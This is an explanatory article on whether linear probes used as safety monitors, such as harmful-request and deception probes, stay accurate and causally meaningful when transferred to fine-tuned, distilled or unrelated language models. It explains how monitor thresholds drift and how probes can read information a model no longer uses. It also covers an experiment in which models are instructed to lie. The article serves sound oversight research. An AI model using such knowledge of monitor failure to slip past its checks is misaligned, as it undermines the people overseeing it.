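# Does a New Model Still Use What a Transferred Linear Probe Reads?

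## What are a linear probe, a probed direction and a transferred probe?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Companies and researchers use probes to detect, for example, whether a user's request is harmful or whether a statement is true. A few hundred labelled examples are often enough to fit a probe, and running it takes one vector multiplication per input. Developers keep replacing their models, and people with a working probe would rather reuse it on the new model than collect labels again. The old probe often still classifies well on the new model, but this doesn't show whether the new model's behaviour depends on what the probe detects. Testing that requires a different kind of experiment.

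### Activations and the probe score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. A stack of layers does the work, and the numbers those layers produce for each token are the model's activations. Most current models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this total, the residual stream, as the sum of the outputs of all previous layers and the original embedding, the vector that first stands for the token. After layer ℓ it is

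h = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer ℓ.

In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, h is a list of 4,096 numbers for each token at each layer. Later layers take their input from the same running total, the residual stream, so information from layer 5 is still available at layer 20 unless something in between cancels it. This makes the residual stream a natural place to attach a probe. The person fitting the probe picks a layer and a token position, often the last token of the prompt.

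Write x for the activation vector at that spot. The probe consists of a weight vector w, with one weight per coordinate, and an offset b. Its score is

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes of this form to harmful and harmless requests. A score above zero means "probably harmful", and the size of the score is the distance from x to the boundary between the classes, multiplied by the length of w. The probed direction is the direction of w. Moving x at right angles to w does not change the score, so a new model's activations can differ from the old model's in thousands of dimensions and still get the same score.

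Accuracy is the share of inputs that fall on the correct side of the threshold. AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC needs no threshold, and it can be high when accuracy is low. Suppose three harmful requests score 2.0, 1.2 and −0.1, and three harmless ones score 0.3, −0.8 and −1.5. With the threshold at zero, the probe classifies four of the six correctly. It ranks eight of the nine possible harmful–harmless pairs correctly, an AUC of 0.89. Now add 2 to every score, as a change of model might. The AUC is still 0.89, but all six requests land above the threshold and accuracy drops from two thirds to one half. A high AUC in a new model therefore means that the probe still tends to rank positive examples above negative ones, but the old threshold may be useless.

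### Two ways to find a direction

The simplest way to get a probe's direction is to subtract the average activation over the negative examples, μ₀, from the average over the positive ones, μ₁. Logistic regression instead finds the weights that make the observed labels most probable. When both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ (the table of how the coordinates vary together), logistic regression converges to w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), a formula given in *The sign of the logistic regression coefficient* (2014). Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns the direction away from the difference between the means.

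In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate of an activation tracks how harmful a request is and the second tracks how long it is. Harmful requests average (2, 0) and harmless ones (0, 0), so length alone doesn't predict harm. Within each class, each coordinate has a variance of 1 and the two have a correlation of 0.8, so longer requests tend to have a higher harm coordinate.

The difference between the class means is (2, 0), which lies along the harm axis. Classifying by that axis alone gives an AUC of 0.92. Logistic regression finds a direction proportional to (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees away. Projecting onto this direction subtracts the part of the harm coordinate that length explains. This reduces the spread within each class from 1 to 0.6 while the means stay 2 apart, so the AUC rises to 0.99. The better classifier therefore puts a large weight on length, which is unrelated to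 harm.

This matters for steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. One unit along the logistic direction raises the harm coordinate by only 0.78 and lowers the length coordinate by 0.62. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compared directions from both recipes in LLaMA-2-13B. They classified a set of true and false translation statements about equally well, but steering with them had different effects. The paper measured the effect of shifting the activations of false statements along each direction, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels them "true" as confidently as it labels true ones. With directions from statements about cities, the difference between means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested a range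 of directions between the two extremes in three more recent models. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for classifying was never the best for steering at the paper's main layer.

A model has thousands of activation dimensions and a probe may be fitted on a few hundred examples, so Σ has no inverse and the fit needs a penalty on large weights. In so many dimensions, a flat boundary often separates the training examples perfectly, and logistic regression with a vanishing penalty then tends towards the boundary with the widest margin. Slightly different data or settings can produce different directions with nearly the same AUC.

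### Where the target model comes from

The source model is the one a probe was fitted on, and the target model is the one it is transferred to. Developers usually begin with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and then train it further. Instruction tuning trains it on example requests with good answers, and is often followed by reinforcement learning on human ratings. Reinforcement learning can also reward checkable results such as correct mathematics or working code. In distillation, a model trains on the outputs of a stronger one. For example, DeepSeek made its small reasoning models by training existing Llama and Qwen base models on 800,000 samples curated with its large model R1.

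In each of these cases the target is a descendant of the source because it starts from the source's weights. The label "distilled" can mislead, because descent depends on weights. A distilled Llama descends from the Llama base model. R1 supplied only training text, so for a probe on R1 the distilled Llama is an unrelated model, much like one that another company trained from scratch.

To transfer a probe to a descendant, the auditor runs the same prompts through the new model, takes the activations from the same place and applies the old w and b. According to *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), the new model must keep the architecture and tokenizer interface, so that layer 12 still corresponds to layer 12. The probe may not score well on the new model, but the calculation is meaningful because the new model's training began with every coordinate in its old role.

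A probe may not even fit an unrelated model, since 4,096 weights cannot be applied to a vector of 3,584 numbers. Equal width would not help much. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged axes. If you rotate it and adjust every matrix that interacts with it to match, the model behaves exactly as before. So of two networks with identical behaviour, one could represent harm on the first axis and the other on the second. A probe with weights (1, 0) would work in the first network but read the wrong coordinate in the second.

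The remedy is a learned map between the two spaces. Sadeghi and Becker run both models on the same neutral sentences, without any labels for the property, and fit a matrix M and an offset c so that M·h_target + c approximates h_source. The source model's probe then scores the translated activation:

w·(M·h_target + c) + b = (Mᵀw)·h_target + constant.

The weights w stay the same, and the vector Mᵀw is the probed direction in the target's coordinates. A steering direction needs a separate map that runs the other way, from source to target, because steering adds a displacement to the target's activations instead of scoring them. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) uses learned linear maps to transfer probes between two sizes of Pythia and steering vectors between two sizes of Gemma 2. Since the map is fitted without the labels, a transferred probe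 can work only if both models encode the property along directions that the map matches up.

A transferred probe, also called a frozen probe, is trained on the source model and applied to the target with its weights unchanged. A refitted probe is a new probe for the same property, trained on the target model's activations or on the same model's activations after an experimenter has altered them. If the transferred probe fails and the refitted one succeeds, the property is still there but has moved. Often both probes lose some performance. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the transferred probe lost about twice as much as the refitted one over a run of reinforcement learning, but this gap alone doesn't show how much of the information moved and how much vanished. Intervention experiments need a similar baseline, the native direction, which comes from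 the target model's own activations. If steering along a transferred direction does nothing, the experimenter needs to know whether steering along the native direction would have worked any better.

### Readable, used, and used along this direction

Suppose a company has a probe for harmful requests attached to its chat model. The probe scores "How can I kill a person?" high and "How can I kill a Python process?" low, and the model refuses the first request and answers the second. This match alone doesn't show that the model refuses because of what the probe detects. That claim involves three separate questions.

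Harmfulness is *readable* if a linear probe can recover it from the activations. The evidence is a good AUC on requests not used in training. That AUC must also beat a sensible baseline, because the probe may only be detecting alarming words. Tsatsos therefore fitted a classifier to the text alone. On prompts written so that harmless requests also contain alarming words, this classifier reached an AUC of 0.728, while the probes on four base models reached 0.878 to 0.931.

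A model uses harmfulness if its output changes when an experimenter removes or alters all the information about harm in its activations. A probe's score can't establish this because, as Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, the researcher trains the probe separately, after the model is finished, and the score reflects what the activations contain, with no link to how the model produces its output. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on synthetic tasks in which one property was pure noise with respect to the task, and probes still recovered it well above chance. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, give the example of a report on harassment that quotes a toxic message, where the model continues the text with the harmless word "removed". The model's activations may represent the toxicity even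 though the next word doesn't express it.

Evidence that a model uses harm information has to come from an intervention. The experimenter removes the information, confirms that a refitted probe performs at chance, and counts refusals before and after. A matched random control, which applies the same operation to random directions of equal number or size, is also necessary because removing anything from a network does some damage.

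*Does the model use this direction?* It does if removing or altering only the activation's component along w changes the output. To remove the component, the experimenter replaces h with h − (h·w)w, where w is scaled to length one. Here too, the test is whether refusals change more than they do when a random direction is used instead.

A model can use the probed property without using the probed direction. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates this with an activation that stores a yes-or-no value y twice, h = (y, y), and a probe that uses the first copy. Deleting that copy changes h to (0, y). If the later layers use only the second copy, the output stays the same, although the model depends entirely on y. If they use only the first, performance collapses, although a refitted probe still recovers y perfectly. A model can also use the direction without using the property. The logistic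 direction in the earlier example mixes harm with length, so deleting it disturbs a model that uses length but not harm. Refusals might change, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model uses harm.

### Necessary and sufficient causes

"The model uses it" can still mean either that it is necessary, so the outcome fails without it, or that it is sufficient, so it produces the outcome by itself. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) discuss this difference for experiments that copy activations from one run of a model into another, and stress that neither property implies the other. Their logic-gate examples carry over easily to refusals.

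A model might refuse only when a text is both harmful and an instruction to the model, rather than a passage to translate. Removing the harm signal from a refused request stops the refusal, but adding the signal to a harmless passage for translation changes nothing. The signal is therefore necessary for refusal but not sufficient. An experimenter who only tried steering on such passages would wrongly conclude that the model ignores harm.

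Suppose a model refuses a request if it detects harm or if the request contains a forbidden word. Adding the harm signal to any innocent instruction triggers a refusal, so the signal is sufficient. But if a harmful request also contains a forbidden word, the model still refuses after the signal is removed. Real networks have similar redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that become active when an experimenter disables the usual ones, and in one study these compensated for roughly 70 percent of the lost contribution. Removing a signal can therefore have little effect even when the model ordinarily relies on it heavily.

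Either verdict also applies only to the prompts used to reach it. If the second model gets harmful requests that contain no forbidden words, the same harm signal becomes necessary.

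## How well do probes keep their accuracy in a new model?

When a developer fine-tunes or distils a base model, a probe trained on the base model usually keeps nearly all of its AUC on the new model. Its threshold transfers less reliably, and some fine-tuning also damages its ranking of examples. A probe can transfer between unrelated models if the experimenter first maps both models' activations into shared coordinates.

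### Four base models and eight successors

Tsatsos trained a probe for harmful requests on each of four base models and transferred it to two successors of that model: DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model and the developer's own instruction-tuned chat model. The training data was the 450 prompts of XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal that includes the questions about killing a person and killing a Python process. Its 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe prompts share the same alarming words.

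Tsatsos always tested the probe on a type of prompt, in both safe and unsafe versions, that had not been used to train it or choose the layer. All three models in a family received the same raw text without chat formatting, and the probe used the average activation over the last eight tokens. Tsatsos applied each base probe to the successors, refitted a probe on every successor, and measured how much the safety direction (the difference between the mean activations of unsafe and safe prompts) rotated.

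| Base model (AUC on the base) | Successor | Transferred probe's AUC | Refitted probe's AUC | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | distilled | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| | instruction-tuned | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | distilled | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| | instruction-tuned | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | distilled | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
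| | instruction-tuned | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | distilled | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| | instruction-tuned | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The transferred probe's AUC is between 0.011 lower and 0.027 higher than on the base model, although the safety direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees. The size of the turn doesn't predict the size of the change in AUC. In distilled Llama, the direction turned by 35.1 degrees and AUC fell by 0.011, while in the distilled 32B Qwen, it turned by 30.5 degrees and AUC rose by 0.010.

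A second test used 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic prompts from OR-Bench, a dataset that other people built using a different method. The base probes were weaker on these prompts, with AUCs of 0.669 to 0.840, but moving them to a successor model changed the AUCs by only −0.015 to +0.053.

Comparing the transferred probe's score with the base model's makes transfer look slightly better than it is, because the classes are easier to separate in the successors. In all eight cases, the refitted probe beats the base model's score, and the transferred probe scores 0.006 to 0.033 below the refitted one. The XSTest evaluation is also small. The confidence intervals for the distilled models include losses of up to 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that the intervals are too narrow because the training sets overlap. The data therefore rule out a large drop but not a modest one.

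Some rotation appears even when the model hasn't changed, because each direction is estimated from a limited set of prompts. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, split 256 prompts per class into halves and computed a direction from each half in the same small Qwen model. The two directions were 6 to 12 degrees apart, depending on the layer. When Tsatsos corrected the distilled models' cosines for this noise, they changed by at most 0.03, so most of a 30-degree rotation is real. The rotation isn't specific to safety, since distillation also rotated 38 directions built from irrelevant labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", by similar amounts.

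### What a rotation should cost

How much accuracy should a probe lose when the classes turn away from it? Suppose that the scores of safe prompts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the scores of unsafe prompts follow the same curve moved up by d′σ. The number d′ is the class separation. Draw one unsafe and one safe prompt at random. The difference between their scores is again normal, with mean d′σ and standard deviation √2·σ, because the variances of two independent draws add. AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

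AUC = Φ(d′/√2), and therefore d′ = √2·Φ⁻¹(AUC),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Now suppose that each class forms a round cloud of activations, with the same spread σ in every direction, and that the centres of the two clouds lie a distance D apart in the successor. A probe along the line between the centres gets a separation of D/σ. A probe at an angle θ to that line gets only D·cos θ between the projected centres, while the spread stays at σ because the clouds are round. The share of the separation that it keeps is

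(D·cos θ/σ) ÷ (D/σ) = cos θ.

For distilled Llama, the refitted probe's AUC of 0.930 corresponds to a d′ of 2.09. A turn of 35.1 degrees leaves 82 percent of that, or 1.71, which gives a predicted AUC of 0.886. The transferred probe scored 0.897. The predicted loss is only 0.044, and under the same assumptions a turn of 60 degrees would still leave an AUC of 0.77. A probe can therefore have a good AUC in the new model even if the geometry has changed a lot.

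On the distilled models, the transferred probes kept 88 to 98 percent of the separation, more than the 82 to 86 percent predicted from the cosines. This is probably because real clouds aren't round and the probe doesn't point along the line between their centres. Suppose unsafe prompts exceed safe ones by 2 on each of two coordinates, but the second is so noisy that the probe gives it almost no weight. If fine-tuning shrinks the second difference to 0.6, the line between the centres turns by 28 degrees and the formula predicts a 12 percent loss. The gap along the probe is still about 2, so the probe loses almost no separation. The angle depends on movement in every dimension, including those the probe ignores.

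The same reasoning allows the opposite result, since a small turn along a heavily weighted coordinate can greatly reduce accuracy. On the instruction-tuned models, two of the four probes kept more than cos θ and two kept less. The excess for distilled models is based on four averages with wide intervals, and Tsatsos treats it as exploratory.

### What the transferred probes detect

These probes respond partly to the appearance of harm. On XSTest they did much better than a classifier given only the text, and prompt length alone performed at about chance (an AUC of 0.508). Their advantage shrank on OR-Bench, where the text classifier reached 0.640 and the Llama probe 0.669, with overlapping confidence intervals. Only the 32B Qwen probe kept a margin of 0.20 over the text classifier.

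At a threshold of zero, the base probes flagged 59 to 81 percent of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions. They also flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, the share of these harmless prompts flagged rose to between 38 and 68 percent, although the AUC barely changed. A threshold chosen on one dataset didn't work on another either. One that caught 90 percent of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19 to 34 percent of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

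Tsatsos ran no causal tests, such as removing or altering activations, and never recorded whether the models refused anything. The labels reflect what a well-calibrated model should refuse, which may differ from what these eight successors actually refuse. A successor that had stopped using harm information in its refusals could have produced the same AUCs.

### Fine-tuning that damages the ranking

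Duan found larger drops in accuracy after much lighter training. The two source models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, were already instruction-tuned. The probes were for harmful requests, personal data in the text, high-stakes situations, and requests that deserve a refusal. They read activations at the last token of the prompt, at six fixed layers.

The models were updated with quantization, LoRA or both. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them, here on general instructions, refusals or the removal of personal data. QLoRA trains such a correction on top of a quantized model. Each combination of model, property, layer, update and training sample counted as one case, for a total of 2,520.

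Quantization barely changed the probes' AUC. The median change was between −0.002 and −0.006, and none of the 840 quantized cases ended below 0.70. After LoRA, the median loss was 0.037, and 43 percent of cases lost at least 0.05. After QLoRA, the median loss was 0.057, and 54 percent of cases lost at least 0.05. About one case in seven ended below 0.70 after either kind of fine-tuning.

How often a probe lost accuracy depended heavily on the property it detected. Across all updates, the loss was 0.05 or more in 57 percent of cases for personal data, 36 percent for harmful requests, 21 percent for high stakes and 8 percent for requests that deserve a refusal. The prompts for the refusal probe came from XSTest. The two studies therefore agree where they overlap, and the good results after distillation come from the kind of prompt on which probes transfer most reliably. Nobody has shown that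 a personal-data probe would keep its accuracy equally well after distillation.

Small losses of AUC can also matter in practice. The harmful-request probes lost a median of 0.024, but when false alarms were limited to 1 percent of harmless prompts, the share of harmful prompts they caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

Most of the lost performance was recoverable. In 42 cases Duan trained a new probe on the updated model, and it regained a median of 98 percent of the lost AUC. Another repair needed no labels. A learned map, like the one between unrelated models, carried the new activations back to the old coordinates, where the old probe could score them. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by a lenient criterion that counted regaining half the lost AUC or exceeding 0.70 as success. The personal-data probes, however, had lost 0.13 to 0.15 and recovered to between 0.853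 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs of prompts reduced performance further, so the repair depended on a real correspondence between the two models. The property was still readable in the updated model, but in a direction that the old probe no longer matched.

### A threshold that moves while the ranking holds

Real model updates move probe scores past an old threshold while the AUC holds. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts on the old model. They then counted how many were flagged on the new model, using the same probes and thresholds. Their main results cover 18 combinations of a public update and a prompt set.

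The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine combinations, nearly all of which went from a base model to its chat version. In the other nine, mostly updates of models already tuned to follow instructions, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The two batches also used different prompt formats, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

The worst case was Mistral-7B, where going from the base model to the instruction-tuned one raised the false-positive rate from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, while the AUC fell from 0.917 to 0.911. The opposite failure occurred between two versions of the instruction-tuned Mistral, where the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74 to 37 percent, while the AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.973. None of the 18 AUCs changed by more than 0.006, so a check based on Duan's criteria would have passed all of these probes.

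A moderate change in the scores can cause such a jump. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, a threshold that 1 percent of them cross sits 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If every score rises by 1.3 standard deviations, 15 percent of harmless prompts cross it.

Varshney used artificial scores to distinguish this fault from a weakened signal. After a large uniform shift, which does not change the AUC, a new threshold recovered 91 percent of the lost accuracy. When the signal weakened relative to the noise, the AUC changed by up to 0.13, and a new threshold recovered only 17 to 37 percent.

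The real updates mostly resembled the shift, with some change in spread. In the second batch, the new mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores accounted for the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90 percent of 63 cases. The new mean alone did so in 73 percent. Refitting the probe changed its AUC by a median of only 0.002, because the frozen probe had lost almost no ranking ability. Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to within 4 percent of its target on average in each of the first nine combinations.

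That repair restores the false-alarm rate but doesn't guarantee the old detection rate. After the Mistral base-to-chat update, the re-set probe caught 35 percent of harmful prompts, down from 40 percent before. Mapping the activations back worked for rankings but was unreliable for thresholds. With one of the two types of map that Shire and Kim tried, the false-alarm rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every combination.

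The content of the training mattered more than its length. After 25 steps of LoRA training on general instructions, Mistral's false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target. After 25 steps on a safety dataset it was 21 times the target, and longer training didn't make it worse. The choice of layer also mattered, since the AUC fell by up to 0.106 in the first batch at layers other than the one Shire and Kim had selected in advance. Duan pooled six fixed layers, whereas Tsatsos used the training prompts to pick the best one, which may explain part of the difference between their results.

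### Moved, rotated or lost

A monitor's performance can therefore drop for different reasons, and comparing the transferred and refitted probes helps to tell them apart.

| What changed | Transferred probe's AUC | Refitted probe's AUC | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scores shifted past the threshold | holds | holds | a new threshold |
| The direction turned away from the probe | falls | holds | refitting, or mapping activations back |
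| The information is no longer linearly readable | falls | falls | nothing at this layer and position |

In the reinforcement-learning run from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, the transferred probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A refitted probe reached 0.792, so refitting recovered only part of the loss. Reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce a probe's accuracy. In a preliminary run by Tsatsos, models trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone had almost the same activations as the base, and the probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002.

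Token position also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for a text's authorship on base models and their post-trained versions in six model families. On the tokens of the text itself, transfer lowered d′ by at most 0.15 at every depth, averaged across the models. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, even probes trained and tested on the same version did worse on the post-trained model than on the base model in four of the six families, on at least one collection of texts. Duan saw a related pattern in a smaller check, where probes lost 0.082 of AUC on the model's response and 0.030 on the prompt.

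A refitted probe can fail even if the model still encodes the property, which may have moved to another layer or taken a form that no linear probe can recover.

### Between unrelated models

For unrelated models, an alternative to the learned map needs no fitting between the models. It runs a fixed set of neutral prompts, called anchors, through both models and describes each activation by its similarity to each anchor's activation.

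Suppose one model's activation for a prompt is (1, 0), and its activations for two anchors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The prompt's cosines with the anchors are 1 and 0. A second model's activations are the same but rotated by 90 degrees, so the prompt is at (0, 1) and the anchors are at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The cosines are still 1 and 0. Describing a prompt by its cosines with the anchors gives the same result under any rotation, and the description has one number per anchor, regardless of the model's width.

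*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) used 48 anchors to transfer a deception probe between three small chat models from different families: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. Each model answered questions about 24 facts, once honestly and once under an instruction to lie as part of a story. The activations came from a layer about two thirds of the way through each network. After rescaling the 48 cosines with the anchors within each model, Nyoma trained a probe on one family and tested it on the others. The AUC ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, with a mean of 0.933. When the test lies came from a bluffing game instead of the story, so both the model and the type of lie were new, the mean was still 0.821.

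The instructions to lie were longer than the plain questions, so prompt length may have helped the probe. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler until the lengths matched. The AUC for transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed at 0.87 to 0.90, but from Qwen to Phi-3 it fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, so the probe ranked honest answers above lies almost every time. The filler disturbed Phi-3's activations unusually strongly, so the experiment doesn't show whether length had been helping the probe. Every lie also followed an instruction to pretend or to bluff, and the probe may be detecting that instruction. Still, the transfer shows that honest and lying prompts have a similar relation to the anchors in at least two of these model families.

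It doesn't show that any of the models uses this difference to produce a lie. Nyoma tried steering Qwen with the average difference between its own lying and honest activations. Adding this direction at first seemed to make the model lie on all eight test facts, but the count only checked that the correct word had disappeared, and the answers were incoherent. When a lie had to be a specific and plausible false answer, the score was 0 of 8. Subtracting the direction from lying prompts restored the truth in 0 of 8 cases. The direction separated the classes well but didn't control whether the model lied. This was a small test of one model, and it leaves open whether removing the information would have changed the answers.

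A larger study gives stronger evidence that the anchor method transfers accuracy. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, joined the activations from all layers into one vector and measured its angles to 300 or 600 anchors. They tested whether probes could predict a model's answer to a trivia question, the correct answer, whether the model's response was safe, and whether a maths solution would turn out to be correct. On average, the transferred probes kept 85 to 99 percent of the AUC above chance that a probe trained on the target model reached. Ordinary probes swapped between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth, scored at chance.

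A failed transfer is poor evidence that the new model lacks the information. A maths probe transferred to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.524, while a probe trained on that model scored 0.785. On one set of trivia questions, every probe transferred to Llama-3.2-3B scored near chance, but one trained on that model did well.

Close alignment between two models is also poor evidence that one can use the other's activations. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, fitted a linear map from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a 410-million-parameter one. The mapped activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the larger model's own. Adding them to the larger model while it answered multi-step reasoning questions did not improve its answers, and substituting them for its own activations made the answers worse.

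## How can a probe stay accurate when the new model no longer uses what it reads?

A probe attached after layer 12 scores an activation computed by layers 1 to 12, but the model's output also depends on what the later layers do with that activation. If training changes only the later layers, every probe score stays exactly the same, however much the output changes. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all the layers, but it can change the first 12 very little.

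A probe can also stay accurate because it detects something correlated with the property, such as wording or topic. Or its direction may combine parts that affect the output with parts that don't.

### Two target models with the same probe score

Suppose each request has a label y, which is +1 if the request is harmful and −1 if it is harmless, and the two are equally common. By layer 12 the source model has computed three numbers:

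- a is y plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.
- b has the same form, but it tracks an unrelated property, such as whether the request is off-topic for a company's customer service.
- c is a second copy of y, with its own separate noise of the same size.

The probe reads a and predicts "harmful" when a is above zero. For a harmful request, this fails only if the noise is below −1, two standard deviations from its mean, so the probe is right 97.7 percent of the time. The source model outputs 3a and refuses when that output is positive.

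Now two developers each fine-tune the model without changing layers 1 to 12. In case A the output becomes 3b, and in case B it becomes 3c. The value of a is unchanged, so the transferred probe is still right 97.7 percent of the time in both target models.

To see what each model uses, we first set a to zero, its average, and then set both a and c to zero. The table shows the effect for a harmful request with a = 1.2, b = −0.7 and c = 0.9.

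| Model | Output | How often the output matches y | Output for this request | With a removed | With a and c removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 3a | 97.7% | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Target, case A | 3b | 50% | −2.1 | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| Target, case B | 3c | 97.7% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 |

Removing a eliminates the source model's output but changes neither target's output. When c is also removed, case A's output stays the same, so it no longer uses the property. Case B's output falls to zero, so it still uses the property but no longer uses the direction. An experimenter who removed only a would wrongly conclude that case B no longer uses harm. Refitting the probe after the first removal would have exposed this mistake, because the new probe could still recover y from c.

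Behaviour alone doesn't show whether the new model still uses what the probe reads, either. The source and case B give the same answer to 95.6 percent of requests, so their refusals look almost identical even though they use different numbers. Case A refuses only half of harmful requests, which ordinary testing would reveal. But if every harmful request in the test set were also off-topic, case A would refuse 97.7 percent of them and pass.

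The example assumes that the probe reads a alone. A probe that weighted a and c equally would be right 99.8 percent of the time, because the two noises partly cancel. Deleting its direction would leave (a − c)/2 in place of a and (c − a)/2 in place of c. Since y cancels out of both, this single deletion would remove the property. How much of the property one deletion removes therefore depends on which copies the probe weights.

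### Why unused information survives training

Training adjusts each weight according to how the error changes when that weight changes. For the layers that compute a, this influence passes through the output:

change in error per unit of a = (change in error per unit of output) × (change in output per unit of a).

In case A the last factor is zero, since 3b doesn't contain a. Once the output stops depending on a, the error no longer pushes the model to improve, alter or erase a. Training can still disturb a as a side effect, because the same weights also compute things the output depends on, and some training methods shrink all weights slightly at every step.

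Some methods deliberately freeze the early layers. Deep Feature Reweighting takes a classifier that relies on a misleading cue and retrains only its last layer, on a small dataset that balances the groups the cue had confused, so a probe on any earlier layer must score exactly as before. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve accuracy on the groups where the classifier did worst, but the classifier remained susceptible to misleading cues.

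Models also keep information that their training task never required. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* tests this with tense and grammatical number as well as the synthetic noise described earlier. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, they kept only past-tense sentence pairs, so tense could not help with any answer. They then fitted probes to tell past from present. For one recurrent network, the probe was 82.8 percent accurate when the network had been trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9 percent accurate when it had been trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Guessing would give 50 percent. The results were similar for whether the subject or object was singular or plural.

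Most of this information came from the network's initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy for this network fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. A fine-tuned language model is in a similar position because it inherits much from its base model that the new task may not need. However, these were small networks of an older type, and the probes had a hidden layer, so a linear probe might not have been able to read the information.

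Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where the model must choose the right closing bracket. Linear probes could recover the nesting depth. On the harder versions of the task, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, yet removing the depth directions from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy. Blocking each closing bracket's attention to its matching opener lowered accuracy by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random connection.

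However, the model did make some use of the depth information. Sharma and colleagues intervened on the vectors that determine where the model attends and found that the depth and distance directions affect its attention. The removal test alone would not have revealed this.

### When the early layers change too

In a language model, the text and the answer are at different token positions. A layer 12 probe on a word in the text depends on layers 1 to 12 at that word and the words before it. The model produces the answer from the last token, which also collects information from the tokens between the text and the answer. Training can therefore change how the early layers process a question that follows the text while hardly changing the activations on the text itself.

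*Represented but misread* describes such a change in Apertus, an openly released 32-layer model that was tested on telling AI-written textbook summaries from human ones. The class separation d′ of the model's answers fell from 0.43 in the base model to −0.04 after the first stage of post-training. A hybrid with the first 8 layers from the post-trained model and the other 24 from the base model scored −0.50, so changes in the early layers were enough to destroy the ability. Copying activations between the two versions at layer 16 had no effect at the summary's tokens, but copying them at the later tokens, which contained the question and the answer cue, transferred the whole difference.

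This evidence has limits. The hybrid did worse than either of its parents, so part of its failure may come from joining mismatched halves. Below layer 14, the summary's own tokens also carried some of the difference in Apertus, but not in OLMo 2, the second model tested.

A training experiment in the same work shows that such a change needs little data. Every run fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations. Some runs added 1,994 questions about whether a person or an AI wrote a German news text, with correct answers, and others added the same questions with random answers. Correct answers raised d′ on unseen news texts to 4.28, an almost perfect ranking, compared with 0.13 for random answers.

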